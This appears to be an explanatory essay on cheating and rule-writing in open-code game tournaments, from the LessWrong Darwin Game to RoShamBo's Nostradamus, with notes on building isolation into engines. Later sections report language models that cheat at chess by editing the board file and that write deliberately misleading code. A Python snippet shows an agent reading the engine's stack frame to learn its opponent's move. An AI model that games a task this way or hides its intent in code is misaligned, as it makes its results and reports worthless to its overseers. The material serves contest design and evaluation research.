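An entry that timed out or crashed was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the entry had defected. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain by stalling or by making an opponent stall. Several competitors noticed that it still left a small incentive to make an opponent time out, because doing so could lower a rival's score. A program that defected against an opponent that timed out got 1 point and the opponent got 0, whereas mutual defection would have given each of them 1.

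The top three of the 21 entries scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the code they received and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected about 80% of the time. But each pair had played only once, so luck mattered a great deal. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, Sy's program came third with an average of 35.0 points, behind entries by Quinn (37.1) and selbram (36.2).

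Quinn's program cooperated with the three entries that always cooperated. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that a program that ran it twice would exceed its own time limit. Quinn had heard that competitors might delete such waits before running a rival's code, and added a timing check that had a small chance of detecting this. Other competitors discussed measuring the depth of the call stack (the computer's list of unfinished function calls), which is greater when another program simulates an entry than when the engine starts it directly. A simulator could defeat both tests by building a complete artificial environment with its own clock.

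selbram's program was meant to copy what its opponent did in simulation, but only if the opponent handled its own source code properly. selbram had expected plenty of mutual cooperation. In the official run, no opponent met the conditions and the program defected every time.

Many of the entries that did read code just looked for particular words, and Oesterheld told Filan that the resulting contest was "a little bit nonsense". The last-place program, for example, cooperated with selbram's program because it found the word "quine" in the text. The results are weak evidence on whether openness promotes cooperation, because hardly anyone had managed to write a program that could use it.

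In 2014 another LessWrong user, tetronian2, ran a tournament in which programs played 100 rounds per match and could simulate each other. Competitors wrote in Haskell, and low scorers were eliminated in stages. The longer match provided a natural end to the simulation chain, because if a program simulates only rounds later than the one it is playing, the chain has to stop at round 100.

Simulation also solved an old problem with Tit for Tat, which cannot punish a defection in the last round. A program that simulated its opponent and found that it would defect at the end could defect first. Against such a program, an opponent scored more by cooperating throughout, which earned 300 points, than by setting off a series of mutual defections.

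TwoFacedTitBot used a cruder test for simulation in this tournament. It ran its opponent against MirrorBot, a program that simulates whoever it plays. If the opponent also simulated naively, the two would keep simulating each other until time ran out. TwoFacedTitBot then cooperated, assuming that the opponent was simulating it too. Otherwise it played Tit for Tat and defected in the last round. DMRB, which tied for first place, used a time limit in a similar way to find opponents that didn't simulate, and searched for the most profitable moves against them. Only three entries didn't simulate.

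These programs cooperated far more than the 2013 programs, but the two tournaments differed in too many ways to attribute the increase to simulation alone. Repeated play, for example, rewards cooperation even when the code is hidden.

### The Darwin Game of 2020

The most eventful of these tournaments took place on LessWrong in October and November 2020. Its organiser, who used the name lsusr, set out the rules in *The Darwin Game* (2020). On each turn, two programs simultaneously chose a whole number from 0 to 5. Each program scored its own number if the two added up to 5 or less; otherwise, neither scored. Two programs could share 5 points a turn by playing 2 and 3 and swapping each turn, but they first had to settle which would start with 3.

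Every entry started with 100 copies in a shared pool. In each round, the engine paired the copies at random for 100 turns, and each entry's share of the points became its share of the pool in the next round. When two copies of the same entry were paired, each automatically received 2.5 points per turn, so an early lead tended to grow.

Competitors wrote their programs in Python or Hy, a Lisp dialect that runs on Python. A built-in function gave each program its opponent's source code. lsusr encouraged competitors to coordinate but forbade anyone to enter several programs that helped one another. The 54 entries included 21 simple programs that lsusr had written, such as one that always played 3.

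Within a day of the announcement, Zack M. Davis had published AbstractSpyTreeBot, which ran its opponent's code to predict the next move. A competitor called Multicore built a more ambitious simulator into EarlyBirdMimicBot, which tried every sequence of 2s and 3s for the next few turns and picked the best. To guard against traps in other programs, it simulated only opponents with at most two opening parentheses in their code. A program needs both to define its required functions, which leaves none for calling anything dangerous.

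This precaution excluded nearly every opponent. In the final run, EarlyBirdMimicBot simulated only two, both of which friends had submitted to give it something to exploit. Another entry, RaterBot, avoided the danger of running its opponent's code by searching the text for 2s and 3s to estimate how aggressive the opponent was.

**The clone alliance.** Vanilla_cabs used open code to organise an alliance. Members submitted the same template, CloneBot, with a space for their own code. The clones would cooperate perfectly with each other until round 90, when each member's own code would take over. They could recognise each other by reading each other's code, whereas many alliances in earlier tournaments had relied on a fixed opening sequence of moves. The clones also compared the members' own code to decide which of them would begin with 3, so they lost no turns to clashes.

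Ten players promised to join. Eight submitted genuine clones, one submitted nothing, and the tenth was Multicore.

Vanilla_cabs had expected betrayal. The template stayed secret from non-members, and Vanilla_cabs left an obvious weakness in it to see who would report it, which only one member did. The recognition check required the opponent's code to match the template up to the members' section. Every later line had to begin with at least eight spaces, so that it stayed inside the intended function.

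Multicore spent more than eight hours looking for a way past this check and found one in how Python handles line breaks. The check split the opponent's code into lines with a standard function called splitlines. This function starts a new line at a character called the group separator, but Python does not treat that character as a line break when running a program. Multicore took the template and replaced every line break with a group separator, starting from the first comment in the move function. The text still matched the template when the check split it into lines. When Python ran the code, it treated the rest of the template as part of the comment, skipped it, and ran Multicore's own code.

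EarlyBirdMimicBot could therefore cooperate with the clones while playing any strategy against everyone else. The clones' check was too lenient because it accepted a program that looked the same but behaved differently, whereas CliqueBot is too strict because it rejects programs that behave identically but look different.

A competitor called Measure stayed out of the alliance and used MeasureBot to attack AbstractSpyTreeBot, whose code was public. *The Darwin Game* describes the method. To simulate MeasureBot, AbstractSpyTreeBot had to create a working copy of it inside its own process. That copy searched back through the unfinished function calls until it found AbstractSpyTreeBot's "move" function. It replaced this function with one that always returned 0, so the real MeasureBot could play 5 on almost every turn and take nearly all the points.

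The simulated copy could detect that its attack had succeeded, but Measure found no way to pass that information to the real MeasureBot, which could only register that its opponent kept playing 0. EarlyBirdMimicBot was immune because it could not simulate MeasureBot, whose code contained far too many parentheses.

lsusr's engine had serious bugs at first, and the first results post now carries a notice that its results are wrong. After two faulty runs, lsusr published the official result in the concluding post of *The Darwin Game*. MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds. EarlyBirdMimicBot then overtook it and won, and by round 1,208 it was the only entry left. The clones died out before round 90, so the code for their planned showdown never ran.

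It is hard to say how much the attacks contributed. AbstractSpyTreeBot made up only about 2% of the starting pool, so beating it 500–0 instead of sharing the points would have raised MeasureBot's early average by about 2%. MeasureBot also exploited the simple programs well, which probably mattered more. Multicore benefited substantially from perfect cooperation with eight clones in a pool of 54, but also from good play against the simple programs, and concluded afterwards that the simulator had been unnecessary.

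An entry by Insub took second place without reading or running any code. It began with 2. If the last two numbers added up to 5, it copied its opponent's last move. Otherwise, it chose at random between a high and a low number.

### Language models as authors of open programs

In the LessWrong tournaments, few people had the time or skill to write programs that analysed other programs. Language models are better at such analysis. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs. With the comments removed and every name in the code replaced with random characters, it still got 84% right, so disguising the names in a program does little to hide its strategy.

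In the main experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a small grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's color. Each contest had ten meta-rounds. Before each one, the model saw the code its opponent had used in the previous meta-round and rewrote its own program, much as in the visible-code variant of *CodeClash*. The program itself also received the opponent's current code during play, which *CodeClash* did not allow.

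To find out whether programs used this second kind of access, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated an Opponent Script Access Score. They marked the input containing the opponent's code and traced it through the program's variables, function calls and conditions. A high score means that the program used the opponent's code heavily while playing. The score was highest in the first meta-round and then fell sharply in both games.

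Despite the drop, the models still took their opponents into account when writing programs. GPT-4o, which served as the judge, found no clear link to the opponent's previous program in only 9.9% of the later programs. In the first meta-round, the model had no earlier code to study, so only its program could read the opponent's code, during play. Afterwards, the model could read the opponent's previous program itself and write a program that already contained the response. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models also found that simple variants of Tit for Tat, which need only the past moves, worked well.

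The 9.9% figure probably overstates how closely models would study an opponent unprompted, because the instructions told them to begin by analysing the previous code, and the judge could read the strategy description containing that analysis. Still, the results suggest that an organiser who shares the previous code has already revealed most of what a capable author would use.

In a smaller experiment on the fragility of CliqueBot, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperated with similar programs rather than identical ones, with no coordination between the two programs' authors. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases in which both had cooperated the round before. This cooperation may not have come from recognising similarity, because the instructions also recommended Tit for Tat whenever the analysis was inconclusive.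 Two programs that both fell back on Tit for Tat would cooperate just as steadily without recognising anything in each other's code.

### Running, deceiving and altering

If a program may run its opponent's code, the organiser has to decide who is penalised when the run goes wrong. In 2013 a program that timed out was penalised even if its opponent had caused the delay. lsusr's penalty in 2020 was harsher, since an entry that used too much computing time could lose all its copies, after which the game would restart without it. Three people asked lsusr what would happen if a program crashed the game while simulating an opponent that contained malware. Penalising the simulating program would make planting a trap an easy way to eliminate a rival, but penalising the trap's author would require the organiser to distinguish deliberate traps from code that is merely slow or badly written.

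Taleuntum, a member of the clone alliance, wrote a program that crashed simulators but never submitted it, and falsely told the other members that it was already in the tournament. Another clone, Incomprehensibot, contained a trap, but it was set for after round 90, which no clone reached. Nobody was disqualified, but the threat seems to have discouraged people from entering simulators, so most competitors made little use of simulation even though the rules allowed it.

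Agents can also write open code that misleads opponents who read it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some of their agents that they could deceive opponents through the logic or presentation of their programs. One of these agents planned a Coin Game program that would predict its opponent's next move while appearing to follow a simple rule. It planned to use harmless-sounding function names, misleading comments and a decoy function that did nothing. The finished program did make the prediction, but it had no comments or decoy. Overall, the deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents, though the opponents were other copies of the same model and might have fared worse against a more skilful liar. Openness cannot prevent this kind of deception, because an opponent can see every line of a program and still misunderstand it.

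Reading code also makes collusion easier to enforce, since an entry can check for a password in its partner's code before making a sacrifice. Filan took part in a later open-code tournament on the prediction site Manifold, where each person could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. He realised afterwards that the best plan would have been to enter two programs that helped a favorite and defected against everyone else, and to bet on the favorite. lsusr had forbidden a single competitor from entering programs to help a favorite, but Multicore got a similar benefit from friends within the rules.

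MeasureBot went further than any of these, because it changed a running opponent. lsusr let the attack stand. Measure's notes in the code describe it as safe for the engine as long as the engine has no function or variable called "move". If lsusr had used that name, the same few lines might have damaged the tournament itself. The rules stopped programs from saving information between rounds, but after the final results one player argued that they did not stop a program from overwriting its own source file. If the engine reloaded the files each round, an entry could have exploited the simple programs for the first 20 rounds and then turned itself into a clone.

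## Writing a rule that separates permitted inspection from cheating

In the Darwin Game, MeasureBot took points by rewriting a running opponent, and the organiser allowed it. Many organisers would call that cheating, but they would have to write a rule against it before knowing what competitors might try. Darse Billings faced this problem in September 1999, while preparing the first international RoShamBo (rock-paper-scissors) programming competition. He explained his rules in a newsgroup, mostly by answering competitors' questions. Four days after his first answers, he had to exclude an ingenious entry.

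### What competitors could use

Each competitor sent Billings a function written in C, and he put all the functions into one tournament program. A function could read two arrays (numbered lists) of both players' earlier moves in the match. Competitors wanted to know what else they could use.

In his first set of answers in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) let entries read the length of the match. Axelrod had kept it secret, but revealing it did little harm in rock-paper-scissors, where an entry gains nothing from knowing which round is the last.

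Billings also let competitors write their own random number generators, as long as each one started from a fixed seed. Computers normally calculate "random" numbers from the seed by a formula, so he could rerun the tournament and get the same results.

Nobody could enter a program that chose every move at random. Billings pointed out that such a program would finish in the middle of the field anyway, because it cannot exploit weak opponents, and there were plenty of those. Of the 43 bots that Lanctot and colleagues later collected, 18 were simple programs from the first contest's standard set, including one that always played rock.

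The answer about match length surprised Jason Hutchens, whose program MegaHAL went on to finish third, because he had wrongly assumed that entries could use only the two arrays. He asked whether they could also identify their opponents, so that they could use what they had learned in earlier matches. Billings replied that opponents were anonymous and that each meeting should take place "with no memory of previous encounters". Another competitor, Sunir Shah, had apparently thought the rules allowed such a memory and planned to keep one, since he later joked that Billings had told him "to stop remembering".

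The ban on memory was easy to break by accident. On the day he announced it, Billings also advised competitors to use static variables, which keep their values between function calls, so a program doesn't have to reread the whole history every turn. They also keep their values when a new match begins, unless the program resets them. Billings's own example reset its counters to zero at the start of each match. If a competitor forgot to do this, their program would have carried information from one opponent to the next, as Danny Champion's program may have done in Axelrod's tournament.

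Billings was more precise about multiple entries. A competitor could submit several programs if they were independent, meaning that one did not lose heavily to another "in order to stack the results". If he had doubts, he would accept only the last program or score the match between the programs as a draw. He could then deal with a suspicious pair without proving their author's intent.

His reply to Hutchens also contained a general rule that competitors should not try to change the results by other means, such as manipulating the tournament program, cracking random(), or tampering with other players' arrays. He called such methods "not in the spirit of the competition". Entries could call random(), the random number generator supplied with Unix systems, whenever they needed a random choice.

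### Nostradamus

On the same day, 14 September, Billings announced that Tim Dierks had won an unofficial "supermodified" class with Nostradamus, a program that reverse-engineered random() and scored 100% against the program that chose its moves at random. Billings congratulated Dierks on his technical skill and his "cheat early and often" attitude, but he excluded Nostradamus from the official contest and warned that he might switch to a different generator.

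By scoring perfectly against the random player, Nostradamus gained points beyond any honest entry's expected score. In a field of 42 opponents, 1,000 extra points would raise an entry's average by about 24 points a match, a modest gain compared with Greenberg's average of 288.

Other entries were in greater danger. Andrew Prock, another entrant, argued that a program should try to predict its opponent while winning and switch to random moves when losing. Shah's programs also switched to random moves if everything went against them. Random play stops the losses only if the opponent cannot predict it. If these programs took their random moves from random(), an opponent like Nostradamus could have kept beating them after the switch.

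Another trick in the unofficial class was Fork Bot, an idea from Dan Egnor, who won the official contest with Iocaine Powder. Billings allowed entries to use standard library functions, including one that splits a running program into separate copies. Fork Bot made three copies of the whole tournament, played a different move in each, and shut down the copies in which it had not won. Billings retired the class after winning it himself with The Matrix, which had complete access to every opponent because it was also the tournament program.

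Junghanns announced the second contest on the news site Slashdot in June 2000, in a post titled *Rock-Paper-Scissors*. By then the cheating bots were somewhat famous. Vivek Mittal, who had spent a week on his own strategy, recalled that one of them had beaten the random player in all 1,000 rounds. Another reader suggested submitting many different programs in the hope that one would meet another and beat it easily. Billings had already forbidden this.

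*Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* (Bédard-Couture and Kharma, 2019) reports that the second contest kept the same rules. But competitors could now read the source code of Iocaine Powder, and one Slashdot reader proposed putting a copy of it inside a new entry to predict its moves. This was legitimate, because anyone could download the code and the entry would still rely only on the moves during play.

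### How a program can predict random numbers

A very small generator is enough to explain how Nostradamus was possible. Suppose the generator stores a whole number from 0 to 8, called its state, and updates it every round:

next state = (7 × current state + 1) mod 9

Here "mod 9" means the remainder after dividing by 9. A player using this generator plays rock if the state is 0, 1 or 2, paper if it is 3, 4 or 5, and scissors if it is 6, 7 or 8. With a seed of 1, the states are 1, 8, 3, 4, 2, 6, 7, 5 and 0, and then the sequence repeats. The corresponding moves are rock, scissors, paper, paper, rock, scissors, scissors, paper and rock. Each move comes up equally often, and the order looks irregular.

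An opponent that knows the formula but not the seed can find the state by elimination:

| Move observed | States that fit all the moves so far | States that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 8, 6 |
| Scissors | 8, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Paper | 3 | 4 |

After three moves, only one possible state is left. The next state must be 4, which means paper, so the opponent plays scissors. It can calculate every later move the same way and win the rest of the match. With this generator, any three consecutive moves are enough to identify the state. An opponent that also knew the seed could win from the first round.

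A real generator has far more possible states, but a player who knows its formula can still learn a lot about the next number. In its usual form, random() stores its last 31 numbers and produces each new one by adding the numbers from 3 and 31 steps earlier, wrapping around to the bottom of the range if the sum is too large. Suppose a player draws one number each round and plays rock if it falls in the bottom third of the range, paper in the middle third and scissors in the top third. If the player chose rock both 3 and 31 rounds ago, both numbers were in the bottom third. Their sum must then fall in the bottom two thirds, so the player will choose rock or paper, with equal probability.

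An opponent that knows this should play paper, which beats rock and ties with paper. The same trick works for every other pair of earlier moves, because each pair narrows the next move to two equally likely options, one of which beats the other. The opponent gains half a point a round on average, or nearly 500 points over a match of 1,000 rounds. The opponent needs only the public moves and a single addition, as long as nothing else draws numbers from the generator during the match. A more thorough program could combine information from many rounds and do better.

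A fixed seed also lets anyone with a program's source code calculate its random numbers in advance. Entries in the first contest did not receive each other's code, so Billings's requirement was fairly safe there. In an open-code tournament, it would have exposed any program that relied on randomness for protection.

To make results reproducible without making moves predictable, an organiser can give each entry a separate secret seed for its random number generator, record the seed, and publish it only after the tournament. The generator should also be cryptographic, so that nobody can feasibly work out its state from its output. With these precautions, the organiser hardly needs a rule against cracking the generator.

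### Three ways to write the rule

Billings's general rule combined a short list of forbidden acts with an appeal to the spirit of the contest. Hutchens had expected a list of permitted inputs instead. Later organisers have used all three approaches, often in the same document.

A list of forbidden acts is easy for competitors to understand, but it covers only what the organiser has thought of. Fork Bot did not crack random() or touch anyone's arrays. To exclude it under Billings's examples, an organiser would have to argue that copying the tournament program counts as manipulating it.

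The rules in *rps tournament*, a contest hosted on the software site GitHub, contain a much longer list of prohibitions. They forbid shared memory, networking, hardware devices, threads, graphics processors and starting other processes. The last of these would have excluded Fork Bot. The most useful rule bans all input and output except through the standard channels that the engine and the program use to communicate. Because it bans everything except those channels, it covers routes that the organiser never thought of.

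A rule can list an agent's **permitted inputs** and forbid everything else, as the formula for a compliant agent's move, *aᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ, rᵢ)*, does. Such a list is hard to write because it must include everything competitors legitimately need. For example, *rps tournament* requires a move in less than a second, so a careful program might want to check the clock. The clock is not among the program's permitted inputs, and it could also reveal how long an opponent took to choose a move.

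A restriction on the programming language can cause similar problems. In the discussion of *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, somebody asked whether entries should use a language that allows only primitive recursive functions, which always finish and so would prevent infinite loops. Another participant objected that programs had to be able to simulate their opponents by running arbitrary valid code, which such a language could not do. The restriction would have removed one of the main tactics the tournament was meant to allow.

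People can dispute a rule even when it permits only two sources of information. In the RoShamBo newsgroup, Perry Friedman offered to bet that his program could beat a human who had no "outside source of randomness". A sceptic calling himself Beldin the Sorcerer demanded a definition. Hutchens suggested that the human could use only the history of the game and their own brain, without watches, coins, dice or calculators. Beldin answered that someone playing a real person could look at a watch whenever they liked.

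Hutchens's restriction was meant mainly to keep the game a test of how well people predict, rather than to hide information. A human with a die would draw on average, and the match would then not measure that skill. The list of inputs could not express this purpose by itself, so such a list cannot exclude Nostradamus if the program worked out the generator's state from the moves, which were a permitted input.

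A rule that appeals to the spirit of the contest can cover acts that nobody thought to list, but competitors have to guess what it means. Three days after Billings used the phrase, Oliver Roese asked whether it would be "in the spirit of competition" to exploit weak programs and fall back on a safe strategy if something went wrong. This was ordinary play, and Hutchens told him he saw no reason why not. A vague rule can thus make honest competitors doubt good ideas, and competitors determined to get around it can still argue about what it means.

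In an open-code prisoner's dilemma on Manifold, Isaac King relied on this approach for people but not for programs. He ran the bots in isolation with his internet connection switched off, so he let them do anything, with one exception. A browser flaw let a bot leave other programs running after it had stopped, and King promised to disqualify anyone who used it to slow down the tournament.

Isolation could not stop the competitors from talking to each other, so King told them: "Your bots can collude with each other, but don't talk to other players". For example, he allowed a bot that cooperated only with programs whose code had an odd number of characters, but its author was not allowed to warn only some of the other players in advance. A private warning would have helped only the author's friends, whereas a bot that recognised others from their code used information that every bot received.

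King added this rule at the request of Benjamin Cosman, who did not want people to try to sell their entries as they had in the previous tournament. Neither of them could think of a way to enforce it. Cosman suggested asking politely, since the stakes were low, but warned that unenforceable rules "just disadvantage conscientious people". This is a good reason to reserve appeals to the spirit of the rules for conduct that the organiser cannot control by other means, and to avoid them if the prize is large.

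### Four tests for a disputed act

An organiser who appeals to the spirit of a contest should at least explain how to decide what it excludes. Four questions settle most cases:

- **Interface:** Did the information reach the agent through the declared inputs and calls?
- **Alteration:** Did the agent change anything, or did it only read?
- **Skill:** Did the agent use the ability that the contest is meant to measure?
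- **Notice:** Could every competitor have known that the act was allowed?

**The interface test** depends on how an agent learns a fact, so it can permit one way of learning it and forbid another. In baseball, for example, the catcher uses hand signs to tell the pitcher what to throw, and a batter who knows what is coming has a large advantage. A runner on second base can see the signs and may legally decode them and pass them on.

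In 2017 the Houston Astros used a camera in centre field to read the opposing catcher's signs. Players watched the video on a screen near the team's bench and banged on a rubbish bin to tell the batter when certain pitches were coming. The league's commissioner, Rob Manfred, explained in his January 2020 ruling that the rules allowed teams to decode an opponent's signs, but not to use electronic equipment to do so during a game. He fined the club $5 million, took away its first two draft picks for two years, and suspended its manager and general manager for a season.

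The batter learns the same thing from a runner on second base as from a hidden camera, but the fielding team can see the runner and change its signs. It cannot defend itself against a camera it does not know about, and the camera works even when there is no runner. An organiser of a programming tournament can draw a similar line between inferring a hidden fact from the opponent's moves, which the opponent can disguise, and reading it from the machine's memory.

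Timing can matter as well as how the information is obtained. In April 2020, Manfred suspended a Boston Red Sox video operator for decoding signs from video during games. The operator's job had included doing the same before games, which was allowed. Tournaments make the same distinction when they let authors, but not their programs, study an opponent's old matches.

Billings did not explain how Nostradamus obtained the state of random(). If it used only the opponent's moves, it passes the interface test, because every entry could read the array that held them. It could also have called random() itself and worked out the state from the results, which contain much more information than moves do. Entries were allowed to call random(), although Billings had provided it for choosing moves, not for studying opponents. Mittal's recollection of 1,000 wins in 1,000 rounds, if exact, is evidence against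 Nostradamus having used moves alone, because such a program would have had no earlier moves to use in the first round of its first match and only a one-in-three chance of winning it.

**The alteration test** is usually easier to apply, and competitors are more likely to agree with the result. An agent that overwrites its opponent's history is no longer playing the game. But some organisers also forbid reading. The rock-paper-scissors website RPSContest can remove a program from its leaderboard for accessing or modifying the datastore, where the site keeps its records, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

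It can also be hard to read something without altering it. *Cheating at Rock, Paper, Scissors*, a set of notes for a talk on cheating in Python, distinguishes between predicting an opponent's move and changing it. The simplest "psychic" bot in the notes finds the opponent's move function, runs it to get a test move, and picks the move that beats it. If the opponent updates a counter or draws a random number every time it runs, the test changes its state, so a bot that seems only to predict the real move may also change it.

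Calls to a shared generator raise the same problem. Each time an entry calls random(), it uses up a number its opponent would otherwise have received. An honest entry that picks a move at random does this too, so the test should count only changes that ordinary play does not cause. A version of Nostradamus that relied on the moves alone would have changed nothing and would clearly pass.

Experiments with language models have produced both kinds of cheating. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models access to a computer and told them to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than they were. Some reasoning models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, tried to cheat without any suggestion that they should. In some attempts they changed the file that stored the position, and in others they ran another copy of Stockfish to find good moves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5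 Sonnet tried such methods only after being told that normal play would not work. In a later Palisade test, o3, a newer reasoning model, also often cheated by default.

Changing the stored position fails the alteration test, but running another copy of Stockfish passes if the agent leaves the original alone. This also reveals no hidden information, since both players can see the whole chessboard. However, the second copy does the playing, so the result is worthless if the organiser wanted to find out how well a language model plays chess. If the organiser was testing whether the model could use the computer's tools to win, asking a chess engine for advice might be the best answer. The instruction to win did not specify which of these the organiser was testing.

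**The skill test** therefore requires the organiser to say what the contest is for. In *Thoughts on RoShamBo*, Billings (2000) described using patterns and tendencies in an opponent's play as a form of opponent modelling, and suggested that programs would need this ability to play poker and RoShamBo at a world-class level. The random player had no such tendencies. Dierks found a pattern in the generator that Billings supplied, which took considerable skill in cryptanalysis rather than in opponent modelling.

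Dierks could have replied that the generator was part of the opponent, and that the point of the contest was to predict opponents. This argument would have been stronger if the opponent's author had written the generator. Billings allowed competitors to write their own, and choosing a weak formula would have been a poor strategic decision that others could fairly exploit. But random() was part of the equipment, so its weakness would have equally hurt every entry that relied on it, however good the entry's strategy.

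The test also explains two rules unrelated to hidden information. Billings refused to accept programs that play at random, even though they violate no information restriction, and *rps tournament* tells competitors not to ignore the opponent's moves. Both rules exclude entries that do not attempt the task. An unofficial class like Billings's suits an entry that fails only the skill test, because it recognises the achievement without affecting the main result.

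**The notice test** protects competitors who hold back because they think something is forbidden. Hutchens had written his program without using the match length, and he learned that he could use it only because somebody else had asked. Billings posted his answers publicly and kept an updated list on the contest's website. Answering privately by e-mail would have favored whoever asked. Very unusual permissions need special emphasis. RPSContest, for instance, encourages competitors to copy and modify each other's programs, though it may disqualify exact duplicates.

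An organiser who also competes needs extra safeguards because they see every entry. King entered his own Manifold tournament and promised to finalise his bots before looking at anyone else's. He also offered to write the code for people who did not know JavaScript, so some competitors had to describe their strategies to a rival.

The notice test gives no clear answer for Nostradamus. Billings had not told competitors that they could crack random(), but Dierks may have written the program before the newsgroup post that prohibited this. If the program used only the moves, it passes the interface and alteration tests, so only the skill test clearly excludes it.

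Excluding an entry under a new rule is harsh on a competitor who followed the old ones. In the discussion of *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, one participant proposed that the organiser consider accepting programs already submitted if a rule change would prohibit them. That would be reasonable for an entry that merely used an unusual tactic, but a poor solution for Nostradamus, which could then have exploited every entry that relied on random(). Replacing the generator was fairer, since Billings did not expect the change to affect any of the other entries.

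## Building the restriction into the software

Billings could exclude Nostradamus because he knew how it worked. An organiser will not always know how an entry works, so it is safer to block a forbidden act in the software than to rely on a rule against it. How easily an agent can reach hidden state depends mostly on how the engine passes information to the agent. Organisers' methods have ranged from a direct function call, which leaves all the engine's data within reach, to pictures of the screen.

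### Agents called as functions

The simplest engine loads all the agents into its own process (a running program with its own area of memory) and calls each one as a function. Billings's tournament program worked this way. The method is fast, and a competitor has to write only one function. But the agents share the engine's memory, so an agent can look there for data that the engine never passed to it.

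Simultaneous moves are an easy target, because this kind of engine has to ask one agent before the other. Here is a minimal rock-paper-scissors engine in Python:

```python
def play_round(a, b, history):
    move_b = b.move(history)
    move_a = a.move(history)
    return move_a, move_b
```

Agent A can cheat like this:

```python
import sys

def move(history):
    engine = sys._getframe(1)
    opponent_move = engine.f_locals["move_b"]
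    return {"R": "P", "P": "S", "S": "R"}[opponent_move]
```

While one function waits for another to finish, Python keeps the waiting function's variables in a record called a frame. The third line of the cheating agent fetches the frame of the engine function that called it. By then the engine has stored B's move there, so A reads it and plays the move that beats it. A wins every round, although its only official input is the history.

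This agent has to know that the engine uses the name "move_b". The psychic bot in *Cheating at Rock, Paper, Scissors* doesn't, because it searches back through the frames for any code file that contains functions called "name" and "move", which every entry in that contest had. To avoid an endless chain of simulations against a copy of itself, the bot checks whether it is already running further up the stack and, if so, plays at random. The notes also suggest rewriting the opponent's code so that its first instruction is to play rock.

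Recent versions of Python have made tampering easier. A function could always read its caller's variables, but Python usually discarded any changes the function made to them. *PEP 667* (Shannon and Gao, 2021) proposed making these changes take effect, partly so that debugging tools would work reliably, and Python adopted this in version 3.13. Agent A can now set B's move to rock and then return paper. An organiser who upgrades Python gives agents this ability even if the engine's code stays the same.

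Blocking dangerous features one by one eventually fails, as Stinner (2013) learned over three years and described in *The pysandbox project is broken*. His program, pysandbox, was meant to isolate untrusted Python code running inside a trusted Python program. In 2013 a security challenge exposed two ways out in less than a day. One used Python's compile function, which translates source code. An attacker could call it on a private file, and the error message would include the line that failed to compile. The other caused an error and used the error report to reach the trusted program's frames.

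Stinner blocked both routes but concluded that the design was wrong. A single bug could defeat it, and the code he would have had to check included more than 126,000 lines of C. By then his protections also prevented ordinary operations, such as deleting an entry from a dictionary (Python's standard lookup table). Running several Python interpreters within one process does not help either. A participant in *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities* pointed out that each one has the full power of Python and is just as hard to contain.

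### A filtered copy of the state

An engine can instead give each agent a copy of the game with the hidden information removed. *Introducing the Hearthstone-AI Competition* (Dockhorn and Mostaghim, 2019) describes a contest that did this for Hearthstone, an online card game in which each player builds a deck of 30 cards. When an agent had to act, the engine called its GetMove function with a partial observation of the game. This contained the visible part of the board, the agent's own hand, the cards left in its deck, and the number of cards in its opponent's hand. Dummy cards replaced those in the opponent's hand and deck. Because the copy still looked like a complete game, an agent could presumably use the game's own code to try out moves on it.

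A filtered copy prevents most accidental leaks. Honest competitors no longer have to work out which variables are off limits, and every entry starts from the same information. But an agent written to cheat still runs in the engine's process, where the real cards are in memory. The Hearthstone contest used C#, which lets a running program inspect objects and read even fields marked private.

The copy can also leak hidden information. If it contains even one reference to the original game, an agent can follow that reference. If a dummy keeps the internal number of the card it replaces, an agent may be able to look the card up. The programmer also has to remember to disguise every kind of hidden information. In Hearthstone, this includes the hand, the deck, and spells called secrets, which a player puts into play without showing the opponent what they do.

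Hiding information in a game that used to show everything can require a partial redesign. *Ms. Pac-Man Versus Ghost Team CIG 2016 Competition* (Williams, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2016) describes the revival of a contest based on an arcade game in which four ghosts chase Ms. Pac-Man through a maze. Agents in the earlier contest saw the whole maze, but in the new one they could see only along straight corridors. The old sample programs were written to rely on every agent's position, so they needed extra checks and a random move for when they saw nothing.

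Competitors also had to submit a separate program for each ghost, whereas one program had previously controlled all four. The ghosts could still send each other messages, but only to report where Ms. Pac-Man was, where the sender was, or where the sender was heading. Each message carried a single number for the location and arrived after a delay. Williams and colleagues wanted the ghosts to share information and not give each other orders. The fixed format makes giving orders harder but cannot prevent it, since someone who wrote two of the ghosts could program them to treat certain false locations as commands.

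### Messages built for each player

It is safer to start with an empty message and add only what the agent may see than to copy the whole game state and remove what it may not. A programmer who later adds a variable to the engine may forget to filter it out of the copy, and the agent will then see it. A message that starts empty omits the variable until someone deliberately includes it.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, used this method for Werewolf. In their version, three of nine players are secretly werewolves who kill someone each night, and all the surviving players vote each day on whom to eliminate. Language models play all nine roles. Before each decision, a part of the software called the context builder assembles what player *i* may know at time *t*:

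*xᵢᵗ* = *f*(public events, *i*'s private events, visible status, *i*'s legal actions)

The private events depend on the role. For example, werewolves learn who their teammates are, and only the seer, who may investigate one player a night, learns the results. The visible status includes who is still alive.

The engine then serialises the message by converting it to JSON, a plain text format for lists and named values. The text contains no references to the engine's objects, so an agent cannot follow one back to the hidden roles. Gao and colleagues stress that the boundary is in the code and not in the prompt. If the prompt had listed everyone's roles and told the model to ignore them, the restriction would have depended on the model following that instruction. Nobody could have told whether a good vote came from sound reasoning or from the listed roles.

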